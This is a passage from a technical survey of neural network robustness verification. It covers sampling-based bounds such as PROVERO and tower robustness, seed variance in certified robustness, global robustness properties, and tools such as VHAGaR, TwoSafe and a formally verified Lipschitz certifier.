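Reweighting also can't provide evidence about kinds of input missing from the test set, such as images from a new camera. If these make up 10% of the inputs in use, and the network is robust on 60% of the rest, the overall robust share could be anywhere from 54% to 64%. Reweighting doesn't help either if inputs of a familiar kind have changed.

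### Two layers of chance

When an analyst tests random points around each input instead of proving robustness there, the results depend on chance in the choice of both the inputs and the points around them. These tests can support the claim that faults are rare near an input, but not that there are none. Zhao defines an input's local probabilistic robustness as the share of randomly perturbed points around it that keep its class. This share depends on how the analyst draws the perturbations, so Zhao recommends matching them to the disturbances expected in use.

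Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, deal with the points around one input. Their tool, PROVERO, tests whether the share p of faults in a neighbourhood is below a threshold θ, with a tolerance η and an error probability δ:

- If p ≤ θ, it answers "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ.
- If p > θ + η, it answers "no" with probability at least 1 − δ.

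If p lies between θ and θ + η, there is no guarantee either way.

The direct method is to estimate p precisely and compare it with θ. For η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, this takes about 55 million points. PROVERO avoids most of them by running easier tests first. It tests whether p is far below θ, then whether p is far above θ. If neither test gives an answer, it halves the distance to θ and tries again. It needs the precise comparison only if p is very close to θ. Each test gets a fraction of δ, so the overall chance of an error stays below δ. With θ = 0.1 and p = 0.3, PROVERO needs 4,246 points.

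Baluta and colleagues ran PROVERO on 33 MNIST networks and 5 ImageNet networks, using up to 100 correctly classified images per network. The MNIST tests used L-infinity radii from 0.01 to 0.25. With θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, PROVERO used an average of about 80,000 points per MNIST image. Fewer than 5% of the MNIST runs and 2% of the ImageNet runs ended without an answer.

ERAN, an incomplete verifier, was inconclusive for more than half of the MNIST images at radii above 0.05. PROVERO gave an answer in over 95% of the cases where ERAN was inconclusive, but it checks a weaker property. A "yes" from PROVERO at these settings means, with 99% confidence, that at most about one point in 900 is a fault, while a proof from ERAN means that there are no faults.

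For each image, Baluta and colleagues also found the largest radius at which PROVERO still returned "yes", with θ and η both set to 0.001. This radius had an average correlation of 0.86 with the smallest perturbation at which a PGD attack succeeded. They suggest using the radius to compare the robustness of two networks. But they calculated each correlation across 25 images within one network, so the correlations show that the radius can be used to distinguish images that are easy to attack from those that are hard, not that it ranks networks correctly.

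PROVERO's guarantee covers one image at a time. To extend it to a population of images, the analyst must also account for the error from sampling the images. Suppose PROVERO, run with δ = 0.01, returns "yes" for 930 of 1,000 randomly drawn images. At 95% confidence, the one-sided Hoeffding allowance is 3.9 points, so PROVERO would return "yes" for at least 89.1% of the population. Wrong answers can account for at most one point of that, so, with the same 95% confidence, at least 88.1% of the population has a share of faults no higher than θ + η. Testing more points around each image can raise this bound by at most that one point, while reducing the 3.9-point allowance requires more images.

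#### An average over both layers

Mu and Lim propose tower robustness, a measure that needs no threshold. It is the probability that the network correctly classifies a random point from the neighbourhood of an input drawn at random from the population. This equals the share of nearby points that the network classifies correctly, averaged over all inputs. The name comes from the tower law, the rule that an average of averages gives the overall average.

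They don't estimate it directly. For each input, an exact binomial test decides whether at most a share κ of the neighbourhood is misclassified, with an error probability of α. If a share A of inputs passes, the tower robustness T satisfies:

(1 − κ)(A − α)/(1 + α) < T < 1 − κ + κA/(1 − α)

The lower bound is calculated as if only a share 1 − κ of the points around each passing input were correct, and none around the other inputs. The upper bound is calculated as if only slightly more than a share κ of the points around each failing input were wrong. The default settings, κ = α = 0.1, are lenient, because an input passes if 22 random points around it are all correct. With these settings, the lower bound can't exceed 73.6% even if every input passes, so a useful guarantee needs stricter ones.

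Mu and Lim applied the bounds to networks trained with six methods, using the 10,000 test images of MNIST (radius 0.1) and of CIFAR-10 (radius 8/255). The best CIFAR-10 network had a lower bound above 90.6%. It was trained with CVaR, which concentrates on the worst part of a random sample of perturbations. The next best network, trained with PGD, had a lower bound slightly above 80%.

The calculation treats the share of test images that pass as the share of the population that would pass. This leaves out a sampling error of only about 1.4 points with 10,000 images, but with 100 it would be 13.6 points. An easier way to estimate T is to draw one random point around each test image. This gives 10,000 independent right-or-wrong results, and the share that are right estimates T to within 1.4 points, without κ or α.

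Mu and Lim's argument for the exact test contains a mistake. In their example, 2 of 30 points are wrong, and the question is whether the error rate is below 1%. The exact test finds no evidence that it is. An approximate interval has a lower limit of 1.5%, which they say falsely signals a rate below 1%. A lower limit of 1.5% suggests that the rate is above 1%, so the two methods don't conflict. The exact test is still the safer choice for small samples.

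Like the mean critical radius, tower robustness doesn't show how the errors are spread across inputs. A score of 95% could mean that the network is wrong at a few points around every input, or that it is wrong at every point around one input in twenty.

#### Very rare faults and a generated population

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, cover both layers and look for much rarer faults. They also explicitly define the population as the output of a program that imitates how people draw letters. The program generates handwritten characters in 50 classes, and the analyst can sample as many independent inputs as needed. The result applies to the program's output, which may differ from real handwriting.

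An input passes if the share of faults in its neighbourhood is at most t. The goal is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, meaning the estimated share of passing inputs is within ε of the true share with probability at least 1 − δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the number of inputs needed grows with 1/ε².

But t can be as small as 10⁻¹⁵, far too small to estimate by ordinary sampling. Li and colleagues use multi-level splitting, which approaches the faults in stages. The method starts with 200 random points and keeps the 10% that come closest to changing the class. It makes small random changes to these to get 200 new points that are at least as close, then repeats the process. Each stage reaches a region about a tenth as large as the one before, so if the points reach a fault after ten stages, the share of faults is about 10⁻¹⁰.

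This is too slow for hundreds of inputs. Their algorithm, ACE, therefore runs it on only a few and fits a straight line to the results. The line then predicts the result for each remaining input from 200 random points around that input. They tested ACE on a network for recognising handwritten characters and repeated each run 30 times. The table gives the average share of inputs that passed, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets. They don't state the radius for this comparison, but their other experiments used L-infinity radii of 0.05 and 0.1.

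| Method | Inputs per run | t = 10⁻⁵ | t = 10⁻¹⁰ | t = 10⁻¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 25 | 96.7% (4.5) | no result | no result |
| Splitting on every input | about 70 | 94.9% (2.7) | 87.6% (3.5) | 76.4% (4.7) |
| ACE, splitting on 60 inputs | 800 | 95.0% (0.4) | 86.4% (0.9) | 73.5% (2.8) |

All three methods took about two hours per run. ACE's results vary least, but they can still be wrong. In each run, 740 of the 800 verdicts are predictions from the line, and the PAC guarantee doesn't cover errors in those predictions. At t = 10⁻¹⁵, ACE's average is 2.9 points below the average for splitting alone, about three times the standard error of the difference, so at least one of the two methods is probably biased there.

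The fall from 95.0% to 73.5% means that about a fifth of the inputs have faults that make up less than one part in 100,000 of the neighbourhood but more than one part in 10¹⁵. A test with PROVERO's thresholds would pass all of these inputs, but a directed attack might find the faults.

The same inference can apply to language models if the analyst states a distribution of prompts to draw from. Zhao's 2025 review lists only one study of a generative system, a text-to-image model, and calls extending the work to other generative tasks an open problem. That study changed characters in the prompt and used a sequential version of Hoeffding's inequality, which allows testing to stop early. A language model can also answer the same prompt differently each time, which adds a third source of randomness. If the analyst draws 1,000 prompts, alters each one at random and collects one answer to each,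 the results are still independent. Finding no failures would put the failure rate for that distribution below 0.3%. The bound wouldn't cover prompts from someone trying to make the model fail.

### Ten networks that differ only in their seed

All of these intervals describe one finished network. A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the starting parameters. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks of the same small design on MNIST, each with a different seed, and did the same on a set of photographs of Mars, in which the network has to detect frost. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image.

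On MNIST, the ten networks had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. But at an L-infinity radius of 0.007, the share of images proved robust averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The small number of images can't explain this much variation. If every network had a true share of 54.3%, testing 100 images per network would give a standard deviation of only √(0.543 × 0.457 / 100), or 5.0 points.

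Le and Cao count only proofs of robustness, so the seeds may affect how easy a network is to verify as well as how robust it is. The average share proved robust fell from 81.6% at radius 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, a steep drop that could partly reflect the verifier's limits.

They also asked whether a seed that leads to more proofs on some images does the same on new ones. They compared the number of proofs on the first 50 images with the number on the other 50, across the ten networks. The correlation was at least 96.6% on MNIST but as low as 31.1% on the Mars images. They conclude that certified robustness may not carry over well from one test set to another.

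Much of this difference is what one would expect from chance. A correlation can be high only if the networks really differ by more than the sampling error. Let s be the standard deviation between networks on all 100 images, and c the part that chance would produce. The real variance is then s² − c². Chance adds 2c² to the variance on each half, because a half has only 50 images. The expected correlation is therefore:

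(s² − c²) / (s² + c²)

| Dataset | Radius | Mean share proved | s, points | c, points | Expected correlation | Measured correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 5.0 | 94% | 98.6% |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 4.2 | 92% | 96.6% |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 4.2 | 34% | 83.4% |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 4.9 | 19% | 31.1% |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 4.9 | 71% | 73.3% |

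In every row, the two halves agree at least as well as this calculation predicts. The prediction is probably a little low, because some images are easy for all ten networks and others are hard for all ten, which reduces the variation due to chance. But a correlation from only ten networks is very uncertain. The 95% interval around 31.1% runs from about −40% to 79%.

The weak correlation on the Mars images is poor evidence that robustness fails to carry over to untested inputs, because the ten networks hardly differ at a radius of 0.0006 and 50 images per half are too few to rank them.

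Le and Cao also warn against training many networks and keeping the one with the best certified robustness. Reporting that network's score on the images used to choose it would be misleading, but on MNIST, choosing the network on one half of the images and reporting its score on the other half would have worked well. Le and Cao made a smaller mistake of this kind by stopping each network's training when it reached a set accuracy on the test set. This probably had little effect on the robustness results, since it influenced only when training stopped.

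### A trained network and a training method

Variation between networks trained with different random seeds doesn't matter to someone who plans to use one particular network. If the premises hold, a check on 10,000 test images gives, to within 1.4 percentage points, the share of inputs on which that network is robust.

A claim that one training method is better than another is about all the networks each method could produce, so a single trained network is a sample of one, however many images the analyst checks. For Le and Cao's ten MNIST networks, the 95% confidence interval for the average share of images proved robust at radius 0.007 runs from roughly 34% to 75%. To narrow that range, the analyst would need to train networks from more seeds, since checking more images would barely help.

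Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers that report improvements in certified robustness. The largest gains ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. Le and Cao consider the gains unconvincing because they are smaller than the spread between seeds in their own experiments.

The missing intervals are a weakness, but the comparison with Le and Cao is indirect. They trained their networks in the ordinary way and report the largest standard deviation among several radii. Networks trained for provable robustness may vary much less from seed to seed. Judging a gain would require the spread across seeds for the same method, dataset and radius.

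A fair comparison of training methods also has to use the same rule for when to stop training. The TRADES method had a reported robust test error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, which researchers regarded as a substantial improvement over standard adversarial training. Rice and colleagues found that this figure depended on stopping early. When they also stopped standard adversarial training at its best point, with the same network design and attack, its error was 42.3%.

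## Claims about every possible input

A statistical estimate from a sample always leaves room for some inputs that fail. People may want a guarantee without exceptions, for instance because an attacker chooses the inputs or because nobody can describe the inputs in advance. The obvious candidate is global robustness, which extends the local claim to the whole input space X:

for all x and x′ in X with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r, argmax N(x′) = argmax N(x)

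No useful classifier can satisfy this formula, so researchers have looked for weaker properties that can hold everywhere.

### Why every classifier fails somewhere

On the line from 0 to 1, the input 0.49 is only 0.01 from the boundary at 0.5, so it fails at r = 0.08. Some inputs still fail at a smaller radius. At r = 0.001, 0.49 passes but 0.4995 fails. Moving the boundary only changes which inputs fail.

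No classifier can be robust at a fixed radius r around every input if it uses at least two classes on a connected input space, such as the set of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. If it were, we could move from an input in class A to one in class B in steps no longer than r. Each step would stay within the radius around the previous point, so the class would never change, and the second input would also have to be in class A, which is a contradiction. For MNIST-sized images and an L-infinity radius of 0.1, ten steps are always enough because no two images differ by more than 1 at any pixel. For example, if an image classified as a 3 is changed into one classified as an 8 in ten equal steps, the class must change in at least one of them.

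*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2025) proves this for any radius above zero when the inputs are real numbers. If the inputs come in fixed steps, like the 256 brightness levels of an image file, the result holds when the radius is at least one step.

Even an ideal classifier would fail the global test, so failing it is not evidence of a bad network. The inputs that fail it may be blends of a 3 and an 8 that nobody will ever write. Measurements by Yang and colleagues suggest that the classes in common image datasets are far enough apart for a boundary to run between them.

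Testing neighbourhoods around a finite reference set cannot prove a claim about all inputs, because each verdict depends only on the neighbourhood tested, though a single counterexample can refute the claim. An analyst also cannot test enough neighbourhoods to cover the whole input space. For MNIST-sized images, a neighbourhood with an L-infinity radius of 0.1 fills at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴ of the space, so covering it would take at least about 10⁵⁴⁸ neighbourhoods. Extending the results to all inputs requires a further assumption, such as a limit on how fast the network's scores can change.

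### Properties that can hold everywhere

#### A limit on how far the scores move

One property limits the change in the network's scores instead of forbidding a change of class. In the form used in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, it applies to one output ℓ at a time:

for all x and x′ in X with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ r, |N_ℓ(x′) − N_ℓ(x)| ≤ d

This suits a network whose output is a quantity, such as the acceleration set by an adaptive cruise control. The user learns that a small sensor error can never cause a large change in the car's behaviour.

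For a classifier, the property needs one more step, because a tiny change in the scores can change the class. If no score changes by more than d, the gap between two scores changes by at most 2d, so any input whose top score leads every other by more than 2d is locally robust. For example, suppose that on the line, the score for class A is always 0.5 and the score for class B is x. At r = 0.08, no score changes by more than 0.08, so every input with a lead above 0.16 is robust. A lead above 0.08 is enough here, because only class B's score changes.

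#### Robustness only where the network is confident

Athavale and co-authors proposed confidence-based global robustness in 2024. The idea is to ignore the inputs near a boundary, where confidence is usually low. Confidence here means the softmax value of the top class, which is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each class's score. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, give the definition for a confidence threshold τ:

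for all x and x′ in X with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r and conf(x) > τ, argmax N(x′) = argmax N(x)

They call this version asymmetric because only one of the two inputs needs high confidence. They introduce a weaker, symmetric version, which also requires conf(x′) > τ.

Suppose a network is 95% confident that a picture shows a dog, and a small change makes it 60% confident that the picture shows a cat. At a threshold of 80%, this violates the asymmetric property but not the symmetric one. If the user rejects every answer below 80%, the symmetric property ensures that no small change can turn one accepted answer into a different accepted answer. An attacker can still turn an accepted answer into a rejected one. This may be harmless if a person then looks at the picture, but not if a vehicle has to act immediately.

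On the line, the lead can serve as the measure of confidence. At r = 0.08, the asymmetric property needs a confidence threshold of 0.08, while the symmetric one needs only 0.04, because two inputs of different classes whose leads are both above 0.04 are more than 0.08 apart.

A softmax threshold is hard to interpret on its own. With two classes, if one score leads the other by 0.08, the confidence is 52%. If the designer multiplies every score by 100, the lead becomes 8 and the confidence rises to 99.97%, although the network still assigns every input to the same class. A guarantee of robustness wherever confidence exceeds 99% may therefore be very strong or very weak, depending on how many real inputs reach that level.

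#### Permission to abstain

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson proposed in 2021 that a classifier should have an extra answer, written ⊥, for inputs where it may not be robust. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, express the resulting property formally. If F(x) is the classifier's answer, and ties are left aside, it reads:

for all x and x′ in X with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r, F(x) = ⊥ or F(x′) = ⊥ or F(x) = F(x′)

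On the line at r = 0.08, the new classifier only has to abstain from 0.46 to 0.54 to guarantee that no small change turns an A into a B, because the remaining inputs of class A and class B are then more than 0.08 apart. A small change can still turn an A into an abstention. To answer only where the original classifier is locally robust, the new classifier has to abstain from 0.42 to 0.58. It then gives no answer for 0.45 but still answers for the other five inputs in the reference set.

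If a classifier abstains whenever its confidence is at most τ, this property is the same as the symmetric one. A classifier that always abstains satisfies it, so the guarantee means little unless the user knows how often the classifier abstains on real inputs.

#### The smallest lead that guarantees robustness

The properties so far require the analyst to choose a threshold first. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, instead look for the smallest threshold that works. For a class c, let m(x) be the score of c minus the highest score of any other class. The network is globally robust for class c at level b if:

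for all x in X with m(x) ≥ b, and every permitted perturbation of x, the perturbed input has class c

The smallest such b is the minimal globally robust bound. On the line at r = 0.08, this bound is 0.08 for class B and just above 0.08 for class A, because the input 0.42 can still move to 0.5.

Once the user has this bound, checking a new input takes a single run of the network. If the lead is at least b, no permitted perturbation can change the class, even if the input is unlike anything in the training set. The bound can also be specific to one wrong class. For an MNIST network, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen found that blackening a 5 × 5 square near the centre cannot turn an image of class 5 into a 4 if its lead is above 2, but ruling out a change to 0 requires a lead above 13.

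### Comparing two copies of the network

A local proof starts from a known input with a known class and checks whether any nearby input gets a different class. In a global proof neither input is fixed, so the verifier has to consider pairs. It joins two copies of the network, one that receives x and one that receives x′, requires the two inputs to be within r of each other, and searches for a pair whose outputs violate the property.

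Boetius and Leue show how existing verifiers can check a property for every permitted pair of inputs. They add a small network before the original that generates the pairs, and another after it whose output is negative exactly when a pair violates the property. Together, the three form one larger network, and the verifier only has to prove that its output is never negative. Besides robustness, they apply this method to monotonicity (raising one input never raises a chosen output) and to a fairness rule that changing only a sensitive attribute must not change the class. They did not test the method experimentally.

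Two copies of the network contain twice as many ReLU units as one, which squares the number of on/off combinations in the worst case. If 20 units per copy can be either on or off, the number rises from about a million to about a trillion. The larger input region adds further combinations, because many more units can be either on or off over the whole input space than in a small neighbourhood, where most stay in one state.

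The verifier can tighten its bounds by using the relation between the copies. Suppose a unit receives s = x₁ + x₂ − 0.7, where both inputs run from 0 to 1. Its output after the ReLU lies between 0 and 1.3 in each copy, so without that relation the two outputs could differ by as much as 1.3. But if each input differs by at most 0.1 between the copies, s differs by at most 0.2. A ReLU never increases a difference, so the outputs also differ by at most 0.2.

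#### Differential zonotopes

Athavale and colleagues build this idea into their tool TwoSafe. A zonotope is a set of points described by a centre and several directions, each with a coefficient between −1 and 1. For an input that runs from 0 to 1 and a radius of 0.1, TwoSafe writes the pair as:

x = 0.5 + 0.45e₀ + 0.05e₁

x′ = 0.5 + 0.45e₀ + 0.05e₂

The shared coefficient e₀ moves both inputs together across the range, while e₁ and e₂ move each one separately by up to 0.05. These formulas produce exactly the pairs of inputs that lie between 0 and 1 and are at most 0.1 apart. The tool then carries three descriptions through the network: one for each copy and one for the difference between them. It must approximate undecided ReLU units, so a proof can fail even when the claim is true.

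TwoSafe handled networks with layers up to 500 ReLU units wide, networks with six layers of 50 units, and networks with up to 561 inputs. Its test cases included a network that classifies particles at CERN and one that recognises human activity from wearable sensors. Athavale and colleagues compare these sizes with 15 ReLU units for the earlier method. They also checked the central parts of their soundness proof with the proof assistant Isabelle. Their statement that global verifiers are limited to tens of neurons is too broad. It may be true of verifiers for softmax confidence, but Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen had already used the lead to analyse a network with 2,077 neurons.

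#### Splitting on differences

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* presents SABRE, a tool for checking the property that limits score changes. SABRE splits a problem by whether a unit's value is higher in the first copy or the second, whereas ordinary branch and bound splits it by whether one unit is on or off.

Suppose the difference before a ReLU lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The verifier's initial straight-line bounds allow a difference of up to 0.1 in either direction after the ReLU, even when there was none before it. Splitting the range at zero gives bounds in each half that allow no difference after the ReLU when there was none before. Both halves are still approximate because the verifier hasn't determined whether the unit is on in each copy, so SABRE remains an incomplete verifier.

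The experiments covered 817 problems on networks for collision avoidance, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. SABRE solved more of them, and in less time, than branch and bound that splits on single units. The gain applies to differences in the scores and doesn't directly guarantee anything about classes.

### How many real images a global bound covers

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's tool, VHAGaR, searches for the highest lead an input can have and still be pushed into another class by a permitted perturbation. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on this lead, which move closer together as the search runs. The lower bound is the lead of an input for which the tool has found a successful perturbation. The solver has proved that no input with a lead above the upper bound has such a perturbation, so an analyst can stop at any time and still have a valid guarantee.

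VHAGaR shortens the search in two ways. If an attack blackens one pixel, units that do not receive that pixel have the same value in both copies, so the tool merges their variables. It also looks for a fragile input with a high lead by running an attack that changes both the original input and the perturbation. Together, these steps made the tool 78.6 times as fast as the solver alone.

The table shows the results for L-infinity perturbations, averaged over all pairs of a class and a wrong class, with a limit of three hours per pair. Each lead is a percentage of the largest lead the network can give to any input. The "highest in dataset" column gives the lead of the dataset image that the network classifies most confidently.

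| Network | Neurons | Radius | Fragile input found at | Proved robust above | Highest in dataset | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, PGD training | 100 | 0.05 | 57% | 58% | 73% | 3.9 |
| MNIST, fully connected, PGD training | 100 | 0.1 | 80% | 81% | 73% | 0.4 |
| MNIST, smaller convolutional | 550 | 0.05 | 23% | 44% | 30% | 180 |
| MNIST, smaller convolutional | 550 | 0.1 | 49% | 59% | 30% | 166 |
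| MNIST, larger convolutional | 2,077 | 0.05 | 25% | 25% | 42% | 4.9 |
| MNIST, larger convolutional | 2,077 | 0.1 | 49% | 50% | 42% | 2.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 550 | 0.05 | 30% | 59% | 46% | 178 |

At a radius of 0.1, the average bound on all three MNIST networks is higher than the lead of the most confident image in the dataset, so the guarantee is true but, on these averages, covers none of the images. More computing time would not change this, because VHAGaR has already found fragile inputs with larger leads than any image in the dataset. At 0.05, the guarantee covers some images on two of the MNIST networks, though the averages do not show how many. On the other two networks, the remaining gap is too wide to tell whether any images could be covered.

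These fragile inputs are mostly unlike real images. When Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen estimated the bound from 70,000 dataset images, they got 42% for the fully connected network at radius 0.1, about half the 80% that VHAGaR found. Over all their experiments, VHAGaR's lower figure was 9.2 times as high as the dataset estimate. Even a large reference set can therefore be far from the worst case over all inputs, and meaningless images can determine the global bound. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen acknowledge that their property covers such noise, but note that nobody has a formal description of meaningful images that could exclude it.

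The bounds for other perturbations varied widely. Blackening a 9 × 9 square in the corner of the image gave a bound of 4% on the fully connected network, far below the dataset's maximum of 73%. But rotating the image by 10 degrees gave a bound of 81% on the smaller convolutional network, above the maximum of 30%, so on average that guarantee covers no images in the dataset.

The researchers also adapted Marabou, a general verifier, to the same task. VHAGaR was on average 130.6 times as fast as Marabou. For every network and radius in the table, Marabou's upper bound averaged more than 100%, which is too high to guarantee anything.

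### One Lipschitz bound for all inputs

A Lipschitz bound avoids comparing two copies of the network each time. For a pair of classes, it is a number L such that one class's lead in score over the other changes by at most L times the distance between any two inputs. If an input's top class leads every other class by more than r times the L for that pair, every point within distance r has the same class.

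Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, calculate L from the network's weights. For each layer except the last, they find an upper limit on how much the layer can stretch the L2 distance between two inputs. They multiply these limits together, then multiply the result by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors in the last layer.

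For example, take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two classes:

h₁ = ReLU(3x₁),  h₂ = ReLU(x₂)

score A = h₁ + 4h₂,  score B = 4h₁

The first layer stretches distances by at most 3. The weights for A are (1, 4) and those for B are (4, 0), so their difference, (−3, 4), has length 5, and L = 3 × 5 = 15. The input (0.2, 0.95) has scores of 4.4 and 2.4, so A leads by 2. At r = 0.1, r·L is 1.5, which is less than the lead, so the input is certainly robust. At r = 0.15, r·L is 2.25, which exceeds the lead, so the test is inconclusive.

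The nearest input of class B is actually 0.203 away, so the input is robust at 0.15 too. The bound is too loose because it is calculated as if the worst stretch in the first layer lined up with the worst direction in the last. In deeper networks this looseness multiplies from layer to layer, so Leino and colleagues estimate L during training and adjust the network to make more training inputs pass the test. A network trained without this goal may have such a large L that hardly any input passes.

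The test is fast because L has to be calculated only once, and each new input then needs just a few subtractions and comparisons. The classifier can abstain whenever the test is inconclusive, which puts the third property above into practice.

An error in L would undermine every certificate based on it, and Tobler and colleagues found such an error in Leino and colleagues' software. Tobler's team trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. This leaves the true L essentially unchanged, but the software calculated a far smaller value. It reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust at an L2 radius of 1.58. Tobler's team found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 (88%) of those images.

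The software also certified any output whose scores were all equal, at any radius, and an attacker could search for an input that produces one. Another flaw was that rounding made L zero for networks with very small weights. These are deliberate exploits and don't show that the software was wrong about ordinary networks. But the software estimates L by power iteration, which gives an approximation that isn't guaranteed to be high enough.

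Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks a proof that the code meets its specification. Their program uses exact fractions and a slower method that always gives a valid upper bound. They applied it to MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers similar in size to those in other recent work on global robustness. They note that some floating-point issues remain, so the proof doesn't rule out all rounding errors.

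### The dispute over local verdicts

Izza and Marques-Silva draw a much stronger conclusion from the impossibility argument. They argue that tests on sampled inputs are always inconclusive about whether a network is robust, because every classifier fails at some input. The sample either includes a failing input or misses one that must exist. They apply this to the verification competition, which tests neighbourhoods around images from existing datasets, and write that "any classifier declared local robust is guaranteed not to be so".

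One example is a one-input classifier trained on five points. Its boundary is at about 0.6946, and the closest training point is 0.7. The classifier would pass a robustness check at every training point for any radius below 0.0054, but it fails at the boundary for every radius.

They also used Marabou on two copies of a network to search for failing pairs at L-infinity radii of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.001. The search took about a tenth of a second or less on a small network for guiding aircraft while taxiing, 0.9 to 1.8 seconds on a fully connected MNIST network, and 29 to 51 seconds on a traffic-sign network. Two convolutional networks, tested only at 0.1, exceeded the one-hour limit. Since failing pairs must exist, these runs measure how quickly a verifier can find one and aren't evidence that the networks are unusually fragile. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the two images in a pair at radius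 0.001 are too close together to be stored as different images in ordinary files.

The critique is right about the unqualified statement that a network "is robust", but it does not make the individual verdicts wrong. Each verdict from the competition's tools covers one neighbourhood, so a proof that the classifier on the line is robust around 0.3 at r = 0.08 remains correct whatever happens at 0.49. A list of such proofs does not prove that the network is robust around every input.

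Izza and Marques-Silva also argue that robustness can never be certified. They rely on a widely used definition, under which one can easily obtain, for any input, a guarantee that the prediction is constant "within some set around" it. They formalize this with the same radius for every input, but the original wording allows the set to shrink near a boundary. On the line, 0.49 has a valid guarantee at every radius below 0.01, and only the boundary point 0.5 has none.

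They raise three objections to the reply that tests should cover only realistic inputs. A distribution inferred from a tiny part of the input space may be wrong. Even a correct distribution makes strange inputs unlikely rather than impossible. Finally, verifiers treat every point in a neighbourhood as possible, so it would be inconsistent to consider only realistic inputs when choosing the centres of those neighbourhoods.

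The first two objections describe real limits on any statistical claim, and a careful analyst already states them. The third is weaker because an attacker who starts from a real photograph can produce any point in its neighbourhood, however unrealistic. It therefore makes sense to choose realistic centres and still check every point around them.

Boetius and Leue share the concern about unseen inputs but recommend addressing it by proving global properties that can hold. They argue that local checks cover the input space only sparsely, and that a network in use will very probably receive inputs far from any its developers tested. They cite recent successes in verifying robustness and fairness as evidence that proving global properties is feasible. VHAGaR's results support the claim of feasibility for small networks, but also show that a proved property may cover few of the inputs people care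 about.

### Choosing between a global proof and many local ones

A global proof is most useful when every combination of input values could occur. For the collision-avoidance networks, many combinations of the five inputs describe a possible encounter between two aircraft, so a guarantee over the whole range covers few meaningless inputs. The same is true of proofs of monotonicity and fairness rules for networks that take a few measured quantities. Unlike a statistical estimate, such proofs also remain valid when the mix of inputs changes.

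For image classifiers, local results on many chosen inputs are usually more informative than a bound over every possible input. Nearly all possible images are noise, and the bound has to allow for the worst of them. One of Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST networks, with 4,804 units, was correct and locally robust on 95.6% of the test images at an L-infinity radius of 0.1. At the same radius, VHAGaR's average bounds covered no dataset images on any of its three MNIST networks. The networks differ, so this is not a direct comparison, but a user who expects ordinary handwritten digits learns far more from the first result.

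Local verifiers have also been used on much larger networks, proving selected neighbourhoods robust on one with 138 million parameters, while the global results here come from networks with at most a few thousand neurons. A designer could train a smaller network, or one with a low Lipschitz bound, to make a global proof possible, but the proof would apply only to that network. If the organisation uses a different network because it is more accurate, local checks on the network in use are better evidence of its robustness than a global proof about the other one.

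An analyst can also combine the two kinds of proof. Suppose VHAGaR has established a bound for each class, and the analyst runs the network on 1,000 new inputs drawn at random. If the network classifies 600 correctly with a lead above the bound for their class, those 600 are robust without further proof. After subtracting 3.9 percentage points for sampling error, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that at least 56.1% of the population is correctly classified and robust. A local verifier then needs to check only the other 400 inputs. If it proves that 350 of those are correctly classified and robust, that minimum rises to 91.1%.
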